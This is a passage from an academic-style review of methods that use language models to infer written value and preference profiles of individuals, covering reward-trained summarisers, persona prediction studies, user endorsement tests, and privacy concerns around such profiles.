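When a person has made few choices, a set of reasons can also predict them correctly by chance. If ten sets each have an even chance of predicting any given choice, independently of one another, the probability that at least one gets all three choices right in a three-choice check is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or 74%. The typical Chatbot Arena user in the study had made only seven choices.

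The researchers tested the method on 89 Chatbot Arena users and 378 PRISM participants, who had discussed values and controversial topics with chatbots. They kept only pairs on which five language models disagreed strongly, which makes the task hard for a model without personal information. The figures are the percentages of new choices that two versions of Llama, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, predicted correctly.

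| What the model gets | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 53.7 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Persona | 59.2 | 53.7 | 55.0 | 53.8 |
| Examples | 55.1 | 62.0 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Persona and examples | 61.6 | 62.0 | 55.2 | 57.0 |

Margins of error are about 4 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.2 for PRISM. (The smaller model wrote its personas using instructions optimised with the larger one.)

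Ryan and colleagues report an improvement of up to 4.4 points on Chatbot Arena, measured against a running list of facts about the user, and 3.4 points on PRISM. The larger model reached both figures with examples and no persona, so the examples account for its whole gain. With personas alone, it scored slightly lower than with no information about the user. The smaller model seemed to benefit from personas, perhaps because it is worse at finding the pattern in examples.

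The full method also improved predictions in 12 of 14 comparisons with models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. But a 70-billion-parameter model trained on many people's choices, with no information about the individual, reached 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding personas raised these scores by less than a point, well within the margin of error. As with the World Values Survey, information about how people usually choose improved predictions more than a description of one person did.

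PRISM's participants had also written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, which allows a rare check on the personas. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched a participant's statement. For the largest model's personas, it found a strong match in 56% of pairs when the statement came from the persona's own user, and in 46% to 47% of random pairs. The personas therefore contain something true about their users, but the match is weak, and the users did not judge it themselves.

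### Training the model that writes the summary

The two methods described so far choose among texts that an ordinary language model has written. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model itself, so that it becomes more likely to write texts like those that earned a high reward.

Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *RLPF*, reward summaries that help predict what people do next. The training data are records of films people rated, books they reviewed and places they visited. A small model, Gemini 1.0 Nano-2, reads 50 activities and writes a summary. Gemini 1.0 Pro, which stays frozen, reads only the summary and picks the person's next activity from four options. The reward for summary *s* is

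*r*(*s*) = *r*ₚ(*s*, *y*) + *w* × min[*C*, *β*(*L* − *l*)]

where *r*ₚ is 1 if the prediction matches the real activity *y* and 0 if it doesn't. In the second term, *l* is the length of the summary in tokens (words or parts of words), *L* is a target length and *w* sets how much length matters. The researchers set *w* to 1, *β* to 0.003 and *C* to 0.0001. A summary shorter than the target therefore earns almost nothing extra, while each token over the target costs 0.003. One that runs 100 tokens over loses 0.3, and at about 333 tokens over, the penalty cancels out a correct prediction.

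Training also includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. If *α* is the weight of this penalty, each update increases

(1 − *α*) E[*r*] − *α* KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

Here E[*r*] is the average reward, and the second term measures how far the trained model's probabilities for its text, *π*, have moved from the original model's, *π*₀. Wu and colleagues set *α* to 0.01.

Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, apply the same idea to students. An encoder reads a student's answers and describes what the student knows, and a decoder uses only that description to predict other answers. Their general reward for a description *S* is

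*R*(*S*) = *φ*(Acc(*X*), Acc(*Y*), |*S*|, *Ω*(*S*))

Acc(*X*) is the decoder's accuracy on answers it has to reconstruct, and Acc(*Y*) is its accuracy on new ones. |*S*| is the description's length, and *Ω* covers any required content, such as a section on misconceptions. *φ* combines the four parts. The main training experiment used a simpler reward, *R*(*S*) = Acc(*Y*), the share of 20 unseen questions the decoder predicted correctly, with no length penalty.

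For each student, the encoder writes several descriptions, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose four descriptions lead to 14, 16, 16 and 18 correct predictions out of 20, for rewards of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so the encoder becomes more likely to write descriptions like the last and less likely to write descriptions like the first.

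### What the training improved

Training for prediction made predictions from summaries more accurate on all three of Wu and colleagues' datasets. The table gives the percentage of next activities that Gemini 1.0 Pro chose correctly, where guessing would score 25%.

| What the model gets | Films | Books | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained summary | 60.7 | 66.4 | 48.3 |
| Summary trained on a model's ratings of its quality | 51.9 | 65.4 | 45.8 |
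| Summary trained for prediction | 71.9 | 70.9 | 56.0 |
| Recent activities, at about the same length | 73.8 | 58.2 | 49.2 |
| All 50 activities | 73.3 | 53.0 | 50.7 |

In the second row, the training reward was a language model's score for qualities such as coherence and coverage. These summaries predicted no better than untrained ones, and considerably worse for films, so a summary that looks good doesn't necessarily help prediction. The trained summaries averaged 200 tokens, compared with 748 for the full list, and predicted better than the full list for books and places. For films, just listing the 13 most recent ones worked slightly better than the summary.

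The trained summaries also beat untrained ones in 16 of 19 tests on tasks that training had not rewarded, including predicting people's favourite film genres. But when Wu and colleagues rewarded predicting favourite genres instead, accuracy on genres rose by 25% relative to the untrained summary, while accuracy on the next film fell by 7%. An encoder trained on toxicity ratings might similarly learn to leave out information about a rater that doesn't affect those ratings, even if it matters for other tasks.

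Berthon and van der Schaar trained on simulated students, so they can check whether better prediction comes with a truer description. A program gave each student arithmetic skills and particular misconceptions, such as getting every multiplication by 9 wrong. They trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 encoder on 800 students with a frozen 27-billion-parameter decoder, then tested it on 200 others. Accuracy rose from roughly 78% to 85%, averaged over the groups of students they report.

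GPT-5 also compared the descriptions with the students' true knowledge. During training, the descriptions became more specific and more accurate about which skills the students had mastered. But the rate at which they identified real misconceptions didn't change significantly, and neither did the number of misconceptions they wrongly attributed to students. An encoder trained on Rosa's judgments could similarly learn to describe more precisely which intrusions she condemns while remaining wrong about whether she minds the intrusion or the secrecy.

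GPT-4o predicted 98% of answers when it received a correct description of the student, so there was clearly room for improvement. Real students are harder to predict. In two filtered datasets of real answers, 68% and 85% of the answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would be about as accurate. Predictions from untrained GPT-5 summaries were 68% and 76% accurate, and training the decoder raised these figures to only 70% and 83%. The encoder training used only simulated students, so its gains may not carry over to real ones.

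### Training both models

In *Learning Pluralistic User Preferences through Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuned Summaries*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) train the summariser at the same time as the reward model that uses its summaries. In their method, PLUS, the reward model predicts which reply a user will prefer and can then guide a chatbot's training. According to the *Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS)* project page, the summariser needs training because it may otherwise leave out the preferences that matter. If users differ in whether they like cats or dogs, an untrained summariser may write about other preferences that don't affect the choices being predicted.

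The later version of the paper, *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, reports that PLUS improved the accuracy of reward models by 11% to 77% over a standard model that treats everyone alike. Gains should be large on some of the test data, because if half the users prefer cats and half prefer dogs, a model that ignores the difference can be right only half the time. Other test sets contrast helpfulness with honesty, which is closer to a difference in values. But a choice between two qualities of a chatbot's reply is still much simpler than the mix of considerations in Rosa's judgments.

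### Whether the text keeps its plain meaning

The main objection to training text for predictive accuracy is that the text may stop meaning what it appears to mean. How this could happen depends on which models can change during training.

| Method | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI, SynthesizeMe | Frozen, but prediction selects the text | Frozen |
| Sorensen and colleagues' value profiles | Frozen | Trained |
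| Prediction feedback, Language Bottleneck Models (encoder training) | Trained | Frozen |
| PLUS | Trained | Trained |

A frozen decoder can't learn a new meaning for "values honesty", so the encoder has to use words in ways the decoder can already interpret. This protects against the two models developing a private code, but the encoder can still exploit the decoder's stereotypes. If the decoder predicts stricter judgments for anyone described as traditional, the encoder can learn to write "traditional" about strict raters even when they aren't. PLUS trains both models, so they could also develop a private code.

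The penalty for drifting from the original model discourages text that the original model would have been unlikely to write, such as strings of odd symbols. But it would do little to stop the encoder from writing "puts honesty ahead of kindness" for anyone who often answers "wrong", because that phrase is ordinary English.

One way to check the text for a private code is to give it to a model that played no part in selecting or training it. The table shows accuracy before and after adding the principles or training the summaries.

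| Text | Original decoder | Another decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Principles for reversed AlpacaEval choices | 26% → 70% (GPT-4o) | 24% → 59% (Claude 3 Opus) |
| Film summaries | 61% → 72% (Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 58% → 67% (PaLM 2 S) |
| Book summaries | 66% → 71% (Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 69% → 73% (PaLM 2 S) |

Most of the gain transfers in each case. Ryan and colleagues likewise found that prompts built with a 3-billion-parameter model improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions. PLUS is the most relevant test because its two models trained together. When GPT-4o wrote replies using the summaries, they won 72% of comparisons with its ordinary replies. So the summaries must contain something that a model outside the training can use.

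Berthon and van der Schaar also paired different encoders and decoders, and found that a strong encoder matters more than a strong decoder. Accuracy was 77% with GPT-4o as the encoder and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the decoder, and 67% with the roles swapped. These encoders were untrained, so the comparison doesn't test for drift.

Transfer between language models is good evidence that the profiles are not written in a code only one decoder can use. It is weaker evidence that the profiles work through their plain meaning, because models may share stereotypes. A matching test with human judges would be useful here too.

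### Readable text and surface habits

Wu and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare trained and untrained summaries. It rated the trained ones better overall in 62% of cases for films, 70% for books and 84% for places, and also rated them more factual. They also applied a standard readability formula based on the length of words and sentences, in which higher scores mean easier text. With training, scores rose slightly for films and books but fell from 47 to 23 for places. Wu and colleagues reasonably reply that such a formula can't measure how well a summary captures a person's behaviour. No human readers took part in these comparisons.

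The trained summaries sometimes repeated stock phrases such as "I am always up for a good recommendation", and occasionally still mentioned things that weren't in the person's record. Training doesn't necessarily penalize the encoder for either fault if the prediction is right. This hardly matters for a film recommender, but a false sentence in a value profile misrepresents someone's character.

Setting a length limit means trading predictive accuracy against ease of checking. In Wu and colleagues' tests on films, longer summaries generally predicted better but received lower ratings for quality. In an example from Berthon and van der Schaar, a 128-token description of a student led to two wrong predictions out of four, while descriptions of 256 and 512 tokens led to none. The 512-token description includes a numbered list of ten weaknesses, so a reader has far more to check.

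Optimising for prediction also brings out habits that people may not know they have. In half of Findeis and colleagues' runs on the original AlpacaEval choices, the constitution included a preference for wordy or redundant replies. The researchers doubt that the annotators consciously followed such a rule. They therefore included a warning in their software that the principles may not be the reasons behind anyone's choices. Style also features heavily in Ryan and colleagues' personas. When they sorted the Chatbot Arena personas by theme, 93 fitted "analytical depth", 82 fitted "structured information" and 8 fitted "social and environmental concerns".

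A reward for content can be just as superficial. In a separate experiment, Berthon and van der Schaar rewarded the encoder for using the word "misconception", and the share of descriptions containing it rose from under 80% to over 95% within a few training steps. Developers can therefore steer the text, but this reward didn't depend on whether the encoder had found a real misconception. Similarly, rewarding an encoder for mentioning honesty or fairness would fill profiles with moral vocabulary without making them truer.

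### Adapting the rewards to values

The basic design carries over to value profiles easily, because it needs only a person's past judgments and some held-out ones. A suitable reward could replace accuracy with log loss, its sign reversed so that higher is better:

*R*(*s*) = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *s*) − *λ* max(0, *l* − *L*)

Here *yᵢ* is the rater's judgment of instance *xᵢ*, *n* is the number of held-out judgments and *λ* is the penalty for each token over the target length *L*. Subtracting the score of a decoder without a profile is unnecessary when comparing profiles of the same rater on the same judgments, because it would change every profile's reward by the same amount.

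But this reward would also encourage the encoder to describe a habit, such as rarely answering "toxic", as a value, unless the decoder already knew how often the rater gives each answer. It would favour the true explanation of Rosa's judgments over a false one only if the held-out judgments included cases where the two lead to different answers.

Training is easier for profiles of students' knowledge than for profiles of values, because arithmetic questions have right answers, a test can include hundreds of them, and researchers can simulate students whose misconceptions they know. Berthon and van der Schaar also assume that a student's knowledge stays constant during a short test. People's values may be stable for longer, but people can change their minds about a case while thinking it over. There is also no verified list of a person's values to compare with the profile.

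One of their experiments suggests a partial remedy. During training, they told the encoder two of each simulated student's misconceptions, then tested it on students without giving it this information. Accuracy reached 84%, compared with 80% when they gave the same information to the decoder instead. For value profiles, researchers could ask some raters to explain their judgments, then give those explanations to the encoder during training. The encoder might learn which patterns of judgment go with which reasons, and apply this to people who have supplied only ratings.

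## Studies that ask people about their own profile

Sorensen and colleagues never showed raters their own profiles, and the crowdworkers who approved most of ValuePrism's items were mainly judging whether somebody could reasonably hold a value. A few newer studies ask participants whether a description of them fits, or compare it with what they say about themselves.

### Values inferred from a month of chat

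For *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people, with an average age of 23, chat with a bot called Day. The researchers told the bot to behave like a curious friend and did not mention values in its instructions. On average, participants sent 159 messages over about three and a half weeks. They also filled in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which measures how much importance people give to 19 basic values, such as achievement, tradition and protecting nature. Each item describes a person in one sentence, and participants rate how similar they are to that person from 1 to 6.

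A language model read each person's chats a few messages at a time, picked out the main topics and placed them on a map under headings such as work, leisure and people. Each topic linked to the messages behind it. Participants gave the map 3.95 out of 5 for representing their values accurately. But many of its entries, such as "cheap chicken recipes", only record what somebody talked about, so a person could agree with the map without recognising their values in it. One participant pointed out that if she mostly discussed her job, the model would have information about only that part of her life.

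In the next, more demanding test, participants read four answers to each of five questions and rated how much each answer was like them, without knowing how the model had produced it. One question was about wealth and another about community and individual freedom. The other three were questions the participant would ask a potential friend, such as what love means. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6.

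| Basis of the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| An opposite persona | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Participants clearly preferred the answers written in their name to those written for the opposite persona. But answers based on random values are a better baseline, and participants rated even those above 3 ("a little like me"). Endorsement ratings, like accuracy, therefore need to be compared with a baseline. On the participants' own questions, the chat-based answers scored 2.56 points above the opposite persona's answers but only 1.13 above those based on random values.

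The ratings also combine what an answer says with how it sounds. Yun and colleagues used a single rating because people in their pilot tests judged the two together. A participant could therefore give a high rating to an answer that has her hesitations and slang but takes a position she rejects, or a low rating to her own opinion in somebody else's voice. In one published example, the opposite persona's answer defends individual liberty in stiff, formal English while the other three answers are chatty, so the participant could have rejected it for its tone alone.

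When the model had a person's 19 questionnaire scores and no messages to imitate, its answers did almost as well as the chat-based ones, so imitating a person's writing style can't explain most of the agreement. Rewriting every answer in the same plain style would test this better. Even then, participants might agree with both an answer and its opposite. One participant gave 6 to both the answer in his name and the opposite one, and explained that they did not contradict each other.

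### Comparing the model's scores with people's own

The model also filled in the questionnaire for each person, using only the chats. It chose the same answer as the person 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. By comparison, two random answers on a six-point scale are within one point of each other 44% of the time.

A better measure is weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses but, like the kappa scores for ValuePrism, is 0 at chance level. The published kappas for the 19 values average about 0.25, ranging from 0.48 for humility to 0.01 for the freedom to develop one's own ideas. On that last value, the model came within a point 75% of the time, probably because most participants gave similar answers, but it could not tell participants apart. Yun and colleagues also report a rank correlation of about 0.58 between the two sets of value scores, but part of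 this may come from priorities that most people share.

Some of the errors had obvious causes. The model gave one participant a low score for wanting to be wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. Another participant rated himself 2 out of 6 for wanting power over people, but the model gave him 5 because he liked provoking reactions from the chatbot. In general, the model overestimated how much people valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition.

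Participants then compared charts of their questionnaire scores and the model's scores, again without knowing which was which. Fifteen chose the questionnaire's chart and five chose the model's. But the questionnaire isn't a perfect standard either. One of the five realised she had misread some items, and another thought that Koreans like herself tend to choose middle answers.

The explanations also changed people's minds, and not always for good reasons. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model gave him a 2 because the subject had never come up, and generated an explanation in his voice that he didn't really think about it. The model had treated his silence as indifference, but its fluent explanation made him doubt his own answer and agree. Thirteen of the 20 participants finished the study believing that AI can understand human values, but people's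 agreement with a profile is weaker evidence when they have read a persuasive case for it first.

### Moral profiles from a role-playing game

In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) had ten participants, aged 21 to 66, play themselves in a game about digital privacy instead of asking them to state their values. In one of the game's eight main scenarios, a concierge asks for help setting up an account and a secure password, and players decide whether to spend time helping him.

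The researchers collected players' self-descriptions, game diaries, questions to ChatGPT, and stories from a discussion afterwards, along with their own notes. They arranged this material in tables, and GPT-4o turned it into a narrative profile of each player. The researchers instructed it to look for tensions and to avoid statements of the form "the user is X". One profile describes a player who knows the risks of sharing personal data but gives way to urgency and pressure from the group.

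Somebody can sincerely value privacy and still hand over an email address when other people insist. A list of values would probably leave out this tendency to give in, although it matters for prediction. A narrative can record both the value and the tendency, so it may predict choices better than a list without describing the person's values any more accurately.

A few days later, the players answered ten yes-or-no questions about new situations, such as whether to scan a QR code outside a café for a discount. De Ninno and colleagues compared three ways of setting up the model to predict their answers.

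| What the model gets | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The tables for each player | 51% |
| The tables and an overview of the game | 68% |
| The narrative profile, the overview and guidance on anthropology | 81% |

The narrative set-up did best, but it differed from the others in several ways, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the narrative form helped or whether a short list of values drawn from the same tables would have done as well.

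The sample is also very small. Ten players each answered ten questions, and of the resulting 100 predictions, the best set-up got 81 right and the next best 68. The margin of error on 81% would be about 8 points even if the answers were independent, which they aren't, because the same ten people answered the same ten questions. The study also doesn't test how well one could do by predicting the most common answer to each question. That could work well for some questions, since most people might refuse, for example, to enter their card details on an unfamiliar website.

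The game may have made players more careful. One player learned about the risks of public Wi-Fi while playing, and the two set-ups with the game overview correctly predicted that this player would refuse to give card details. A model could improve its score by predicting that everyone will be cautious after a game about scams, without capturing any differences between players.

The narrative set-up predicted only six of the ten answers given by a player with a background in law enforcement. He had presented himself as an expert, but said in the questionnaire that he would scan the QR code without checking where it came from. The study shows that play can produce material for a profile, but it's too small to establish how accurate such profiles are or which kind works best.

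### One person, several relationships

Building a profile from a person's conversations with one chatbot means assuming that the person shows much the same values to everyone. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, tested this assumption with 79 chat logs from 18 people, who each supplied three to seven. They built a separate profile of each participant for each friend, relative, colleague or group the participant chatted with.

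Their system splits a log wherever nobody writes for two hours. A language model then rates the participant from 1 to 5 on ten Schwartz values in each conversation, or records that there is no evidence. This option matters because it keeps silence from counting as opposition, the error that caught the man in Yun and colleagues' study. The profile for a relationship is a weighted average of these ratings, with weight

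*w* = (0.2 + 0.8 × *I*/100) × *C*/100

where *I* is the model's score for how much the conversation reveals about values in general, and *C* is its confidence about the value in question. Both run from 0 to 100. With a confidence of 80, a highly revealing conversation gets a weight of 0.8 and an empty exchange of greetings gets 0.16.

To test whether the profiles differed, the researchers built them from 70% of the conversations and matched each remaining conversation to the closest profile. This matching identified the right relationship 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance, and beat chance for 16 of the 18 people. The profiles therefore differed, but only modestly, since most conversations were matched to the wrong relationship.

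Before seeing any results, participants had also rated statements such as "I show more achievement toward this person than toward that one", covering up to ten of the largest differences the system had found in their own chats. Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the system about the direction of the difference 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better evidence than approval given afterward, because the results could not have influenced their answers. The differences ranged from small to large across participants, but the system could distinguish all of them from chance.

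These differences don't necessarily mean that a person's values change. One participant scored high on achievement in a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible, where achievement was the main topic. Another scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in a project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. Koo and colleagues therefore call what they measure *demonstrated values* and don't treat any profile as more authentic than another.

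A single profile can still go wrong if it comes from one part of someone's life. Suppose Rosa is blunt with colleagues but gentle with her father. Her work messages alone would suggest that she puts honesty first, and her messages to him that she protects people's feelings. Averaging the two would describe her as caring moderately about both, which is inaccurate in either setting. A written profile could record that she "is frank at work but softens bad news for her family."

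How Rosa speaks to her father also differs from how she judges cases, since she may speak gently and still think it wrong to hide his diagnosis. *Value Faces* did not test moral judgments, so it does not show whether separate profiles would predict them better than a combined one. A direct test would be to write one profile from each relationship and one from all of them, then compare how well they predict judgments of new cases about family and work.

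### A questionnaire profile with a different purpose

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026), the profile comes from the person's own answers to the 57-item questionnaire. The researchers had answers from 959 Americans and selected 152 profiles that differed as much as possible. Their stated goal is for a chatbot's advice to express the priorities of the person asking, not to predict people's choices, so they test whether a reply emphasises the right values.

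The method multiplies how important a value is to the person, compared with her own average, by the value's relevance to the question, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. In this invented example, Rosa asks whether to put a tracking app on her grandmother's phone.

| Value | Importance to Rosa | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to choose one's own actions | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Care for people close to her | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
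| Personal safety | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Protecting nature | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The system prompts the chatbot to emphasise the two values with the highest products, freedom and care, and to give less weight to safety. Nature is Rosa's highest value but is irrelevant to the question. The calculation resembles Kaleido's rule with a personal weight added, but the result guides a reply instead of producing a verdict.

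Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this on scenarios in which two values conflict. The table gives the average rank correlation between a person's priorities and the values that another language model found in the reply.

| What the chatbot gets | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 | 0.214 |
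| Values selected for the question | 0.372 | 0.354 |

Selecting the relevant values worked better than giving the whole profile with both models, probably because a full profile doesn't show which of the 19 priorities matter, and the irrelevant ones weaken the effect of the rest. The selected version also includes an explicit instruction about what to play down, and results got worse when the researchers removed it. Training the Llama model to express particular values, in addition to selecting them, raised its correlation to 0.522.

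The comparison somewhat favours selection, because the same classifier selects the values for the prompt and determines which values count in the score. When 51 people rated replies on a six-point scale, those written using the selected values scored only slightly higher (4.62) than those written with no personal information (4.44).

Those readers weren't judging whether the replies suited their own values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh avoided that question because people might respond to other qualities of a reply, much as participants in the chat study responded to tone. So their results aren't evidence that a profile predicts its owner's judgments, or that the owner would endorse the advice. They do suggest testing a decoder that is given only the lines of a value profile that bear on each case.

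### When a person edits her profile

Different values can produce the same ratings, so an encoder can't always identify which ones a person holds. An obvious remedy is to let the person correct the encoder's inference. Sorensen and colleagues compare this process to reflective equilibrium. The encoder infers general principles from someone's ratings, and that person then considers whether she endorses them and changes the ones she doesn't.

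Suppose Rosa replaces the line "Puts honesty ahead of sparing people's feelings" in her profile with "Values honesty, but not when the truth would only hurt." She has thought about it and is sure the new line is right. Researchers then test both versions on 20 new cases that she has already marked wrong or acceptable. The decoder always gives the answer it predicts a probability of 80%.

| Version | Correct when both versions agree (15 cases) | Correct when they differ (5 cases) | Accuracy | Log loss |
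|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 4 | 80% | 0.50 |
| Edited | 12 | 1 | 65% | 0.71 |

On one reading, the edit made the profile less accurate because Rosa described the person she would like to be, while her judgments show that she still puts honesty first. A participant in Yun and colleagues' study thought people do something similar on questionnaires, answering in ways that make them feel better about themselves. If the profile is meant to describe the values that guide her present judgments, the original line should stay.

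On the other reading, the edit is right and some of the judgments are out of date, because Rosa marked those cases quickly, before she had thought about when honesty is cruel. The lower accuracy then measures how far her principles have moved from her earlier answers, and rejecting the edit would hold her to judgments she no longer accepts.

To help decide between these readings, researchers could ask Rosa to think carefully about the five cases on which the versions differ, without showing her her earlier answers or the decoder's predictions. If she repeats all five answers, her new principle doesn't fit what she believes about real cases, and she has a reason to revise it. If she reverses the four answers that counted against the edit and keeps the fifth, the edited profile correctly predicts her answers in 17 of the 20 cases, and the original does so in 12.

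Neither outcome would be conclusive. People change some answers whenever they are asked again, so the study needs a comparison group that reconsiders cases without having edited a profile. Rosa may also reverse her answers just to match a sentence she recently wrote. If the decoder applies "only hurt" to more cases than she meant, clearer wording could restore the lost accuracy without any change in her values.

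None of these studies tested edited profiles in this way. De Ninno and colleagues' method includes a step for refining profiles, but they did not carry it out. Koo and colleagues suggest that a later version could let users correct the ratings.

### Privacy and profiles written with the person

An inferred profile can harm someone even if it is right, because it may reveal something they never chose to disclose. In Yun and colleagues' study, 17 of the 20 participants worried about companies building value profiles, although 14 had not felt uneasy about seeing their own chats analysed. One participant said that Day, the chatbot, had seemed like a person but had been taking notes in the background.

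The people whom participants talked about had even less control. When a participant describes her mother's politics, the system can start to infer the mother's values without her consent. *Value Faces* raises a similar problem, because its model reads both sides of a conversation. Koo and colleagues removed names, ran the model on university-managed servers and deleted the messages afterwards, but several people in their pilot sessions still held back sensitive conversations. Withholding conversations protects privacy but makes the profile less complete.

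Accurate profiles also make manipulation easier. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that advice matched to someone's values is likely to be more persuasive, whatever its purpose. They call for informed consent that people can withdraw, and for systems to disclose when they have tailored a reply to a person's values.

A person may have to live with a false profile that she has never seen. Sorensen and colleagues expect their method to work less well for people whose values ordinary language doesn't capture. Their clustering method offers a partial remedy by assigning a rater to a shared profile instead of writing one about her. This reveals less about her as an individual, but the shared profile can misdescribe her, as any group label can.

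They suggest that it may be better for people to create their own profiles, for example through an interview, so that those people decide what to reveal. Such a profile can draw on more than ratings, but it has the weaknesses of self-description, such as flattering answers and values that are hard to put into words.

A person and a model could reduce both kinds of error by writing the profile together, provided that the person describes her values before seeing the model's version, as participants in *Value Faces* did with their relationships. The model would then show where her past judgments seem to conflict with her description, giving the cases behind each line and a reason to doubt it. Yun and colleagues recommend this kind of friction so that people question an explanation instead of accepting it.

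Seeing the evidence helped participants in *Value Faces* disagree with their profiles. Two of them found mistakes that they could not have found from a list of values alone. One accepted the broad pattern in his profiles but rejected the claim that he had finished a task out of concern for his group, saying that he "just wanted to get things done". The other objected to a low score for universalism because the model had taken a joke with his mother literally.
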